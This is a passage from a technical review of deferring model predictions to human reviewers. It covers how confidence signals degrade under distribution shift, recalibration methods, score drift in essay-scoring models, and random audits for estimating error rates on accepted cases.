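The same figures imply that the ensemble was right on about 92.4% of the days the learned model accepted, slightly less often than on the days it deferred. The policy sent 44% of days for review and caught about 42% of the ensemble's errors, roughly what reviewing the same number of days at random would have caught. This doesn't mean the policy failed at its own aim, because some errors were much worse than others and it was designed to avoid those. But it is a poor choice for an operator who wants higher overall accuracy.

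Yu and colleagues also report that a model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days, a higher share than the ensemble achieved without review. A later-year test should include a simple baseline like this, since deferral can look useful just because the model is weaker than it needs to be.

### Twelve other models on the same river

Results from one ensemble are little evidence about which confidence signal to use, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other models. They also added a third signal, the model's own confidence recalibrated separately for warm and safe predictions.

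The learned error model and recalibrated confidence each had a lower cost than raw confidence on six of the 12 models. The learned error model had a lower cost than recalibrated confidence on seven, but its average cost was 0.0082 a day higher. Resampling whole test years gave an interval from −0.0002 to 0.0172 for that difference. The interval covers variation between years for these 12 models and doesn't apply to other models.

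On average, six signals therefore did no better than the model's confidence with a correction fitted to the same labels. The learned model helped most with a model that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident, cutting its cost from 1.478 to 0.566 a day. Among ordinary models, calibration error was only weakly correlated with the saving (0.28, interval 0.12 to 0.41), and the interval for the rank correlation included zero.

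### Ten other stations and the always-review fallback

Yu and colleagues then applied the Columbia River model to ten other river stations without refitting it. The model was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station. Yet Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review, because the model was still confident on many of the days it got wrong.

EcoTrust has a separate shift detector for this situation. It measures how far each day's weather and flow are from the training data, accounting for correlations between the measurements, and flags any day farther away than 95% of training days. The policy then treats a flagged day as having at least a 50% chance of error, whatever the model's confidence. At these costs, that sends every flagged day to review.

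The detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so the policy always sent the case to a reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, this gives a loss of exactly 1 per day, which was the lowest of any option at eight stations. A rule trained to imitate good deferral decisions did better at the other two.

Under this fallback, the model contributes nothing, so overall accuracy equals the reviewers' accuracy. The detector flagged the rivers as different but did not help in choosing which days to review. When the researchers fixed the workload at half of all days, with reviewers right 95% of the time, the cost was 1.773 a day with the learned error model and 1.778 with Chow's rule. With no review it was 1.865, so reviewing half the days reduced the cost by only about 5%.

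An exam programme couldn't hand-mark every answer for long, so most operators would use such a detector as a warning to stop relying on the old model until they had labelled some new cases. The detector would also miss concept shift, such as a change in the rubric.

### What happens to error ranking as shift grows

Researchers had reason to distrust a model's confidence on shifted data well before these experiments. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared methods of estimating uncertainty as the data shifted further. According to Herzog and colleagues, the estimates got worse as the shift grew, even where accuracy was still acceptable.

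*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) examined this problem in a model that could skip questions. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. When the model's own probabilities decided which to skip, it could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. A separate error predictor, trained partly on other unfamiliar questions, raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy. Both papers predate today's models, but later work has found the same weakness.

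Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective accuracy fell below what the best possible ranking of the same outputs would achieve. The gap widened as they distorted a simple artificial dataset more strongly. They also examined a real shift by testing a cancer-detection model on tissue images from a different hospital. They conclude that models make confident errors under shift, so abstaining no longer leaves them with the easy cases.

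The most detailed recent test, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), uses satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, while one was an untrained baseline. The classifiers learned to name the kind of scene in four collections of clean images. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

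They had each classifier abstain on the 10% of images it was least confident about, then measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank to zero as the corruption grew. It fell slightly below zero for the untrained baseline under cloud and for three of the satellite-trained encoders under sensor noise. In these cases, the classifier was right more often on its least confident images than on the rest.

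Part of this decline is arithmetic. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, abstaining on a tenth of cases can raise accuracy on the rest by at most a ninth of the model's overall accuracy. Even if every image it abstained on was one it would have got wrong, a model that is right on 84% of images would gain 9.3 points, and one that is right on 15% would gain only 1.7.

Lehmann and colleagues also report a measure that combines all coverage levels. They plot the error rate on accepted images against coverage and take the area between that curve and the curve for a perfect ranking of the same outputs. A random ranking would give an area of about $-a \ln a$ for a model with accuracy $a$. Comparing the measured area with this value shows how far the ranking had moved from perfect towards random.

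| Test images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% | Measured area | Area for a random ranking | Measured as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Heaviest motion blur | 0.47 | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Cloud, middle severity | 0.34 | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Heaviest cloud | 0.15 | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

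The third column and the last two are calculated from the reported averages, and averaging over models and collections makes the ranking look somewhat better than it was. They still show that the ranking itself got worse but stayed better than random. Under moderate cloud, it was about halfway between random and perfect, even though two-thirds of the outputs were wrong.

Deferral can raise overall accuracy even when the gain on the accepted images is zero. If a model is right on 15% of images and a reviewer on 90%, deferring any tenth of the images raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points, to 22.5%. That is still so low that the operator should stop using the model instead of adjusting its threshold. Under complete cloud cover, a reviewer would have little information to work with either.

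These shifts are synthetic, and the severe ones are far larger than most year-to-year changes. Lehmann and colleagues cite a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and time period, on which accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20%. Moderate motion blur caused a similar loss, lowering mean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.66. Their results are better evidence of how confidence scores become unreliable as a model's accuracy falls than of what an operator should expect next year.

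### Signals designed for shifted data

Some of the loss may come from how systems calculate confidence. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) proposed confidence measures based on margins, the gaps between a classifier's highest raw score and its scores for other categories. They tested these measures on ordinary cases mixed with shifted inputs and with cases from categories absent from the classifier's training data.

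When there are more than two options, cases can rank differently by margin (the highest raw score minus the second highest) than by top probability. Suppose a classifier gives four options raw scores of 4, 2, 2 and 2. The top probability is 0.71 and the margin is 2. With scores of 4, 2.5, −5 and −5, the top probability rises to 0.82 but the margin falls to 1.5. The second case is therefore safer by probability but less safe by margin.

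Liang and colleagues report that their margin signals were more reliable than existing ones across a range of tasks and classifiers, including under moderate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports a similar advantage for signals based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a case's features are among correct and wrong outputs. These results suggest that when the data shift, a model still holds information about its errors that its top probability doesn't capture.

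Liang and colleagues compared rankings over all possible thresholds on the test data and left the choice of threshold for later work, so their results don't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would work on new data.

### Thirty months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues tested malware detectors on apps from later years, using thresholds fixed in advance. They trained ten detectors on 67,953 Android apps from 2021, set the thresholds on the first half of 2022, and tested from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they retrained every detector on 400 newly labelled apps that the detector had been unsure of. The results therefore describe a policy with regular retraining, and they involve no human decisions on deferred cases.

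The comparison covered 16 combinations of detector and confidence signal, including variants. In all of them, the 400 apps with the lowest confidence each month contained more errors than 400 chosen at random would. Those 400 apps made up 11.7% of arrivals on average and contained between 17% and 31% of the errors. Confidence was therefore still useful, but at least two-thirds of the errors were among the other apps.

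Thresholds worked less well on later data. Herzog and colleagues set each threshold to send 400 apps a month to review. The number of new apps later fell from 5,600 a month to 1,700, which by itself would have reduced the average sent to review to about 300. With the thresholds frozen, the median across the 16 combinations was 210 apps a month. One detector sent 104, and another sent 1,159. Resetting the thresholds each month using the previous six months of confidence scores, without any labels, raised the median to 358.

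Abstaining also seemed to make many detectors worse, lowering the F1 score on accepted apps for nine of the 16. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and gives no credit for correctly passing a harmless app. Only about one app in ten was malware, and detectors were often unsure about apps they had correctly identified as malicious. Abstaining removes those correct detections, which can lower F1 even if it removes errors too. One detector, DeepDrebin, had an error rate of 4.6% on the half of apps it was most confident about, compared with about 8% for a typical detector on all apps.

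### Where error ranking survived

Herzog and colleagues also replayed some of the detectors on older collections of apps, with different numbers of new labels each month. The table shows error ranking, measured by AUROC, in the first and last six months of each test, and how fast the detector's F1 score rose or fell.

| Test period | Detector and confidence signal | Share of new apps labelled | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, last six months | F1 change per month |
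|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 to November 2018 | DeepDrebin, own probability | 1.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.12 points |
| July 2020 to November 2021 | DeepDrebin, own probability | 4.6% | 0.76 | 0.46 | +1.81 points |
| July 2020 to November 2021 | DeepDrebin, own probability | 18.5% | 0.75 | 0.52 | +1.06 points |
| July 2020 to November 2021 | DeepDrebin, own probability | 37.0% | 0.78 | 0.75 | +1.87 points |
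| July 2022 to December 2024 | HCC, own probability | 11.7% | 0.64 | 0.65 | −1.04 points |
| July 2022 to December 2024 | HCC, comparison with similar labelled apps | 11.7% | 0.62 | 0.48 | −1.04 points |

An operator can't judge from a detector's performance how well its confidence ranks errors, because the ranking can fail even when performance is steady or improving. In the 2020–21 test with the fewest labels, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by almost two points a month, while its confidence went from being useful for ranking errors to slightly worse than chance. HCC's probability, by contrast, ranked errors as well at the end of its test as at the start, even though its F1 score fell by about a point a month.

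How much the cases changed seems to matter more, as confidence ranked errors better in these examples when the new inputs still resembled the old ones. On the Columbia River, the later years came from the same place and season as the training data, and confidence still ranked errors well, with an AUROC of 0.869. When the same model was applied to rivers unlike anything in its training data, choosing days by confidence saved little. On the satellite images, the ranking degraded less under motion blur than under heavy cloud.

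Similarity to known cases can also be a poor guide to which predictions are safe, when new errors look like familiar cases. In the 2022–24 malware test, errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical. This made one signal misleading, because it scored apps as safer the closer they lay to known groups. On the 1% of apps with the safest scores, the detector was wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the average rate. Lehmann and colleagues found a related pattern in image encoders. Encoders whose internal description of an image changed little when the image was corrupted tended to stay confident when they were wrong, although one encoder was a clear exception and the researchers don't claim to have shown a cause.

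Fresh labels helped in the 2020–21 test, but only in large numbers. DeepDrebin's ranking was close to chance by the end with almost a fifth of new apps labelled, but labelling more than a third preserved most of its ranking ability. In the 2013–18 test, labelling 1.5% was enough, presumably because the changes in those apps affected the detector less.

The choice of signal mattered. The two HCC rows in the table use identical predictions, but only the detector's own probability kept its ranking quality. That probability isn't always the safer choice, though. On the 2013–18 apps, with 400 labels a month and a different training method, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for HCC but rose from 0.86 to 0.90 for DeepDrebin.

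## Recalibrating on earlier data and checking that it carries over

If a model has become overconfident, its operator can fit a correction to its confidence scores without replacing the model. The correction usually leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so an operator who always sends the least confident tenth to humans will still send the same cases. But if the operator sends every case below a fixed threshold, the correction can greatly change how many are sent.

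Even then, the correction does only what moving the threshold would do. Suppose the engine is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, and the correction turns 0.90 into 0.80. Deferring cases with a corrected confidence below 0.80 is the same as deferring those with an original confidence below 0.90. In the earlier example of the overconfident exam engine, a correction that brought the least confident fifth of answers back below the old threshold would have gained the same 2 points as moving the threshold did.

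One advantage of recalibrating over moving the threshold is that an operator can compare calibrated confidence with other figures, such as markers' accuracy. If markers are right on 85% of a group of answers and the engine's calibrated confidence on them is 0.80, deferring them to markers should help. An operator who compared an uncalibrated 0.90 with the markers' 85% would wrongly leave the answers to the engine.

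Calibration also makes confidence scores from different models comparable. Suppose a programme uses a separate model for each question, and a confidence of 0.85 means 90% accuracy on one question and 70% on another. Correcting each question separately ranks the second question's 0.85 answers below the first's, which makes the combined ranking better at identifying likely errors. Yu and colleagues' separate corrections for warm and safe days on the Columbia River could reorder cases in the same way. However, each group needs enough labels of its own.

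Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* that choosing which cases to defer for the sake of calibration can lower accuracy. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on two groups of cases, and is right on 99% of the first and 70% of the second. A system that accepts only the second group is perfectly calibrated on the cases it accepts, but it defers the group on which the model is almost always right.

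### When only the proportions change

A correction can keep cases in the same order by predicted probability but change their order by confidence. Suppose an engine estimates the probability that an answer deserves a pass, and awards a pass if that probability is above 0.50. Its confidence is the pass probability when it awards a pass, and one minus that probability when it doesn't.

Now suppose the share of answers that deserve a pass falls from 50% to 35%, while passing answers and failing answers each look the same as before. This is the label shift described earlier. If $\pi$ is the old share of passes and $\pi'$ the new one, an old pass probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

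$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here the last factor is (0.35/0.65)/(0.50/0.50), or 0.54, so the odds of deserving a pass fall by almost half for every answer.

| Old pass probability | Old output and confidence | New pass probability | New output and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | pass, 0.70 | 0.56 | pass, 0.56 |
| 0.60 | pass, 0.60 | 0.45 | fail, 0.55 |
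| 0.35 | fail, 0.65 | 0.22 | fail, 0.78 |

The correction keeps the pass probabilities in the same order but changes the order of the confidence scores. The answer in the first row was safer than the one in the last row before the correction (confidence of 0.70 against 0.65) and is riskier after it (0.56 against 0.78). In the middle row, the correction also changes the output.

With a threshold of 0.60, the old engine deferred answers with a pass probability between 0.40 and 0.60. After the change, the answers that belong below the threshold are the ones the uncorrected engine scores between 0.55 and 0.74. Without a correction, the engine would therefore send markers mostly answers that don't belong below the threshold. It would also keep awarding passes at probabilities between 0.60 and 0.65, although those answers now deserve to fail more often than to pass.

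Correcting the probabilities for a change in prevalence does not change the order of confidence if the model gives every case the same output. Suppose a screening model gives every patient a risk below 50%, so its output is always "no disease", and the prevalence of the disease then falls from 5% to 2%. The correction lowers every patient's risk, for example from 20% to 9%, but the riskiest patients are still the least confident cases. The deferral rate does change, because with a confidence threshold of 0.90 the model used to defer everyone with a risk above 10%, and after the correction it defers only those whose old risk was above 22%.

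The formula requires an estimate of the new proportion, which can come from a random audit sample. If 35% of 400 audited answers deserve a pass, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 40%. The corrected probability for the answer that used to have 0.70 could then be between 0.50 and 0.61. The formula fails if passing or failing answers look different from before, as they would under a revised rubric.

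Platt scaling can make roughly this kind of correction because one of its two parameters shifts every score up or down. Temperature scaling can't when there are only two options, because it leaves a probability of 0.50 at 0.50 and keeps cases in the same order of confidence.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change that order. It computes the confidence from raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ as

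$$c = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose a question has five possible scores. One answer gets raw scores of 2, 0, −10, −10 and −10, and another gets 3.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their confidence is 0.88 and 0.89. At $T = 2$ it is 0.73 and 0.59, because the higher temperature shifts the second answer's probability toward all four of its other possible scores. This example is deliberately extreme, and confidence would change less in most cases.

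### Whether a correction from one period helps in the next

Lenders can compare predicted and actual defaults over many years. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, of which about 20% ended in default. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the loans issued before 2010 and tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018.

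The first policy left the model unchanged. The second fitted an isotonic correction every year on the previous year's loans, and the third retrained the model every year on the previous three years. The fourth updated the model only when the borrowers' characteristics had changed enough, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations over the whole period.

| Average over nine years | No change | Yearly recalibration | Yearly retraining | Drift-triggered |
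|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Ranking of defaults (AUROC) | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| Year-to-year change | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Total assumed cost | 0 | 9 | 45 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error by about a quarter, almost as much as yearly retraining did, but only retraining improved the ranking of borrowers, as measured by AUROC. If the model predicted that every borrower would repay, its errors would be exactly the defaults, so this AUROC would measure how well the model ranked its errors. In that case, a lender that only recalibrated would have kept making the same poor choice of cases to defer.

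The third row is the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error. Recalibration made these changes larger, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to corrections that overreact to noise. I doubt that explanation because the data average more than 100,000 loans a year, though the early years may have had far fewer. The correction may instead have suited the previous year but not the next. The difference between policies is also uncertain. Rahman and Tabassum computed intervals by resampling years, which places distant years next to each other and exaggerates the yearly changes. Their interval for the unchanged model, 0.033 to 0.078, excludes the observed value of 0.032.

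The drift-triggered policy is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its trigger levels using the same nine years, and they favoured steadiness over calibration. A close variant that recalibrated once instead of twice had an average calibration error of 0.026, compared with 0.032, so the extra recalibration may have made calibration worse.

The assumed costs are 1 for a recalibration and 5 for a retraining. One retraining and two recalibrations therefore cost 7, and the reported 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training, which the unchanged model's cost excludes. The test also assumes that the lender knows by the end of each year which of that year's loans will default. A real lender would have to fit the correction on older loans.

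Recalibration did more damage in a test on advertising clicks. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied predictions of whether people would click on an advertisement (CTR is the click-through rate). The data covered 40.4 million advertisement views over ten days in 2014, and about 17% of the views led to a click. Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on the next four, then repeated this with every date moved one day later. Liu fitted a Platt correction and an isotonic correction on six hours of fresh data before each test day, except the first, when the fitting took place during the day's early hours. This gave 48 uses of a correction, and Liu repeated them all with three random starting points for training.

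The corrections cut calibration error by as much as 61%, and cut it most where the uncorrected model was badly calibrated. But they increased it in 14 to 17 of the 48 uses, depending on the starting point. In the worst case, a Platt correction more than doubled the calibration error of logistic regression, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

The correction failed in that case even though Liu had fitted it on a million views, which rules out sampling error as the main cause. On the evening before the test day, the model's click predictions were 0.7 percentage points too low on average, so the correction raised them. On the test day, the uncorrected predictions were 0.3 points too high, and the correction left them about 1 point too high.

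Calibration error did not grow steadily with time. For logistic regression, it averaged 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 on the four days after the first training period, so the model was best calibrated on the last day. After the second, it averaged 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107, and the last day was the worst. An operator therefore can't assume that a recent correction needs no check or that an old one has failed. The data cover only ten days of clicks, so they are weak evidence of how calibration changes over years.

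Earlier researchers had also found that corrections can fail on later or shifted data. Liu reports that Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that a correction fitted on unshifted data did not keep models calibrated when the data shifted, and that Pan and colleagues found in 2020 that Platt and isotonic corrections could worsen calibration on these same click data.

The calibration errors in Liu's test were all small, and correcting them made little practical difference. In a simulated auction for advertising space, recalibration changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Errors of about one percentage point would probably affect a deferral policy just as little, unless many cases lay close to the threshold.

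### More labels or a wider spread of labels

Liu also varied how much recent data was used for the correction. The next table covers the 36 uses in which the test cases stayed the same. The ranges show the results for the three starting points.

| Hours of data before the test day | Labelled views, median | Uses in which calibration error rose, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 million | 15–18 |
| 3 | 0.28 million | 16–20 |
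| 6 | 0.74 million | 13–17 |
| 12 | 1.86 million | 3–5 |
| 24 | 3.83 million | 9–11 |

The improvement at 12 hours came mostly from the longer span rather than the larger number of views. A sample that Liu drew from all 12 hours, the same size as the one-hour set, achieved 88% of the full 12-hour set's improvement over the one-hour set. This sample raised calibration error in 4 to 7 of the 36 uses, compared with 15 to 18 for a set of the same size from a single hour.

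Going back 24 hours doubled the data but made the results worse again. The added hours ran from midnight to noon, and corrections fitted on them alone made results worse on average. They were also the oldest hours, so Liu couldn't separate the effect of their age from that of the time of day. The best span for another system could be quite different.

The advantage of spreading labels out should apply more widely, because cases from the same hour, or answers to the same question, tend to be wrong together. Suppose an engine's accuracy at a given confidence averages 80% but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an operator labels $n$ answers to each of $q$ questions, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about

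$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{q} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{qn}}$$

This is 2.6 points with 1,000 answers to each of four questions, and 2.2 points with ten answers to each of 40 questions. The second design gives a slightly better estimate with a tenth of the marking.

### When candidates keep their order but scores move

The order and the level of the scores that engines award can also change separately. The next two studies examine scores, not confidence, so they don't test whether a confidence correction carries over. They are relevant because an engine will be wrong more often at the same confidence if its scores move up or down while the markers' scores don't.

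Gui's *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) tested 24 essay-scoring engines, built from six language models and four methods of turning their output into a score. Gui trained the engines on essays from an English-language exam taken in the year 2000, then compared their scores for 300 other candidates from that year with those for 78 candidates from 2001. Each candidate wrote two essays, which examiners had marked on a scale equivalent to 0 to 15.

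One of Gui's coefficients measures how consistently the engines and the two tasks rank the candidates. It was 0.773 in 2000 and 0.769 in 2001, where 1 is perfect consistency. A second coefficient also counts differences in level, such as uniformly higher scores on one task, and it fell from 0.763 to 0.533. Neither coefficient measures agreement with examiners, so the first shows only that the rankings were about as consistent in 2001 as in 2000.

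The level changed because the engines scored the two 2001 tasks very differently. Their average scores on those tasks were 1.64 points apart, about five times the 0.31-point gap in examiners' marks. On the held-back essays from 2000, the gap in the engines' scores had been only 0.27 points. The 2001 gap ranged from 0.86 to 2.34 points, depending on the scoring method.

Adding the same number of points to every 2001 score would not have fixed this. If the engines and examiners gave the same task higher scores, the engines' gap between the two tasks was 1.33 points too large, so a single correction would have left one task about 0.67 points too high and the other about 0.67 too low. Each task and each scoring method needed its own correction. The 2001 data covered only two tasks, which is too few to show how large such a gap usually is.

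Changing the model can have the same effect even if the exam stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. The other four version changes moved scores by +125, −71, +45 and −19 points, so the direction of one update did not predict the direction of the next.

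The simplest remedy is to have humans score a set of anchor essays, measure each version's average difference from those scores, and subtract that difference from the version's scores. Sunkavalli simulated this many times on the existing scores. With 100 anchor essays, the average shift between the two Sonnet versions fell from 133 points to 0.1. Subtracting an estimated average should bring the average shift close to zero, so the spread is more informative. In 95% of the simulations, the remaining shift was within 13 points of zero.

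Most of the error on individual essays remained after the average shift was removed. The next table shows the typical distance (root mean squared error) between the judges' corrected scores and human scores on other essays.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
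| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Correcting with ten anchor essays achieved about three-quarters of what correcting with 100 did. The most flexible correction did worst because it overfitted the anchor essays. For one harsh judge, subtracting the average difference cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The judge was still wrong on about a quarter of essays at the pass mark, and the operator could not identify which ones by shifting its scores.

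### Fitting and testing a new correction

An operator with a new year of data has to decide how many cases to label. Zollo and colleagues put the usual number for recalibration between a few hundred and a few thousand. A few hundred are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. If the model is right on 84% of 400 random cases, the 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either way. Estimating accuracy within a single confidence band takes more labelled cases overall. If accuracy there is about 80%, the operator needs roughly 250 cases from that band alone to estimate it within 5 points.

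With only a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice because it has just two parameters to fit. Liu cites 2005 work by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana in which isotonic regression matched or beat Platt scaling at around 1,000 labels. The click data had far more labels than that, but neither method was consistently better. Isotonic regression had the lower average error after the first training period, and Platt scaling did after the second.

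The labels should come from a random audit sample. Deferral already produces human decisions on low-confidence cases, but a correction fitted only on those would have to be extrapolated to cases above the threshold, where the engine's output is used without human review. An operator can add the deferred cases to the audit sample as long as the fit reduces their weight to match their share of all cases.

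**Recent or pooled labels.** Last year's labels are plentiful but may be out of date, and this year's are few. Suppose the old labels put accuracy at a certain confidence at 85%, and 200 new ones put it at 76%. If accuracy at that confidence typically changes by $b$ points from one year to the next, and the new estimate has a standard error of $s$ points, the best weight for the new estimate is about

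$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + s^2}$$

This assumes that the old estimate has negligible sampling error and that upward and downward changes are equally likely. With 200 labels, $s$ is 3 points. If accuracy typically changes by 5 points a year, the new labels get a weight of 0.73, and the combined estimate is 78.4%. If it typically changes by only 1 point, their weight is 0.10 and the estimate is 84.1%. An operator can estimate $b$ from past years, but three or four years give only a rough figure.

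The operator should hold out some of the newest labels and use them to compare the old correction with the new one. If the correction is for the rest of this season, the holdout should be the latest week or two. If it is for next year's questions, the holdout should consist of whole questions, since a correction fitted on some answers to a question will look too good on other answers to it. A random split is misleading here too. When Liu trained and tested logistic regression on a random mix of all ten days, its calibration error was only 55% to 62% of its error on the first day after the first training period.

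**A rule for keeping the old correction.** One way to compare two corrections is by squared error. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the output on holdout case $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The improvement on that case is

$$d_i = (c_i^{\text{old}} - z_i)^2 - (c_i^{\text{new}} - z_i)^2$$

The operator switches only if the average of $d_i$ exceeds zero by a margin chosen in advance, such as two standard errors. Squared error is a better basis for this decision than ECE, which can fall even when the probabilities get worse overall. In 9 of the 48 uses in Liu's main test, ECE moved in the opposite direction from log loss, another measure of the quality of probabilities.

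Suppose 300 holdout answers all have a confidence of 0.90 under the old correction and 0.80 under the new one. Each correct answer then counts 0.03 against the new correction, and each wrong answer counts 0.17 in its favour. If the engine is right on 240 of the 300, the average improvement is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0046, and the operator should switch. If it is right on 252, the average improvement is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0042, and the operator should keep the old correction. If the holdout covers only a few questions, the operator should estimate the standard error by resampling whole questions.

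No test described here shows that this rule works. Liu tried a simpler rule, recalibrating only when the uncorrected model's calibration error over the latest six hours was above a limit. With the limit chosen on the first training period, the average error after the second was 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always using the isotonic correction and 0.0083 for never correcting. The six-hour error correlated only weakly with the next day's, at about 0.39. Comparing corrections on held-out labels uses more information than the six-hour error alone, but it also relies on recent cases resembling later ones. An operator with several years of data should replay the rule on them before trusting it.

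The old correction is a sensible default only while the model stays the same. When Liu retrained the same neural networks from different random starting points, their calibration error often changed as much as a correction would have changed it. After retraining the model or changing its version, the operator should also compare the new correction with the new model's uncorrected confidence.

Better calibration does not guarantee higher overall accuracy, because at a fixed threshold recalibration affects only the answers whose confidence scores move across it. If recalibration sends more answers to markers, and the engine would have scored those answers more accurately than the markers would, the operator should lower the threshold.

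## Monitoring the deferral rate and the error rate

Once a system is in use, humans mostly see the cases it defers, so the operator gets many labels for low-confidence cases and almost none for the cases the model decides itself. Errors in the latter group go unseen. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that judging a model only on cases with known answers can bias the result. In lending, the missing labels are those of rejected applicants, because a bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

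In the earlier exam example, markers' decisions on deferred answers would show the engine's accuracy falling by 5 points, from 65% in year 1 to 60% in year 2, when the engine was overconfident. Its accuracy on accepted answers, which no marker checked, fell by about 10 points, from 96.25% to 86.1%. The deferral rate also fell, from 20% to 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

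Earlier test results don't establish the current error rate. Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, note that language-testing companies often cite results on historical data as evidence of reliability, although the responses keep changing. Complaints don't establish it either, because people choose which scores to dispute. Texas raised more than 13,300 scores after 64,489 requests to rescore written reading answers in spring 2026, and humans had first given 42% of the scores it raised, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Those figures are weak evidence about the answers that no school disputed.

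### Estimating the error rate from a random audit

The operator can measure errors on accepted cases with a random audit sample. Humans judge the sampled cases without seeing the model's output, and the operator then looks at the ones the system accepted. If there are $n$ of these and the model is wrong on $k$, the estimated error rate and its standard error are

$$\hat{e} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}\,(1-\hat{e})}{n}}$$

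Suppose the exam engine marks 100,000 answers a year, in the same proportions as before, and the audit includes 400 accepted answers. In year 1, about 15 of these would be wrong, or 3.75%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.1%. In the overconfident year, about 56 would be wrong, or 14%, with an interval from 10.9% to 17.7%. An audit of this size is easily large enough to distinguish the two years, but each year's estimate is still rough.

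To estimate the rate to within $d$, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e\,(1-e)}{d^2}$$

audited cases. For an error rate of 3.75% and a margin of one point, that is about 1,390. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the audit, so a programme with a million answers needs about the same audit as one with 100,000.

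The operator estimates overall accuracy by putting $1-\hat{e}$ and the markers' accuracy on a sample of deferred answers into the formula given earlier. If experts adjudicate 200 deferred answers and find the markers right on 85%, the estimate is 94.0% for year 1, give or take 1.8 points, and 85.9% for the overconfident year, give or take 3.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the overconfident year comes from the accepted answers, so extra expert time should go to checking those.

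A single marker is a poor judge of a more accurate engine. In the exam example, markers would be right on 90% of accepted answers, compared with the engine's 96.25%. Suppose that in the 400 audited answers, a marker spots 12 of the engine's 15 errors, repeats the other three, and wrongly disputes 37 of its 385 correct scores. Counting every disagreement as an engine error would give 49 errors, or 12.3%, more than three times the true rate of 3.75%. If an expert settles the 49 disagreements, the count drops to 12, or 3.0%. That is slightly too low, because nobody checked the three errors that the marker repeated. The expert should therefore also read a random sample of the answers on which the marker and the engine agree.

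**Unequal sampling rates.** Some operators audit cases near the threshold more heavily than the most confident ones. A plain average of the results would then overstate the error rate. To correct for this, the operator divides each error by the probability $\pi_i$ with which the audit selected that case, and divides the total by the number of accepted cases:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{acc}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{audit}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

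Here $e_i$ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose that in year 1 the operator splits the 400 audited answers evenly between two confidence bands.

| Confidence | Accepted answers | Audited | Chance of selection | Errors found | Estimated errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
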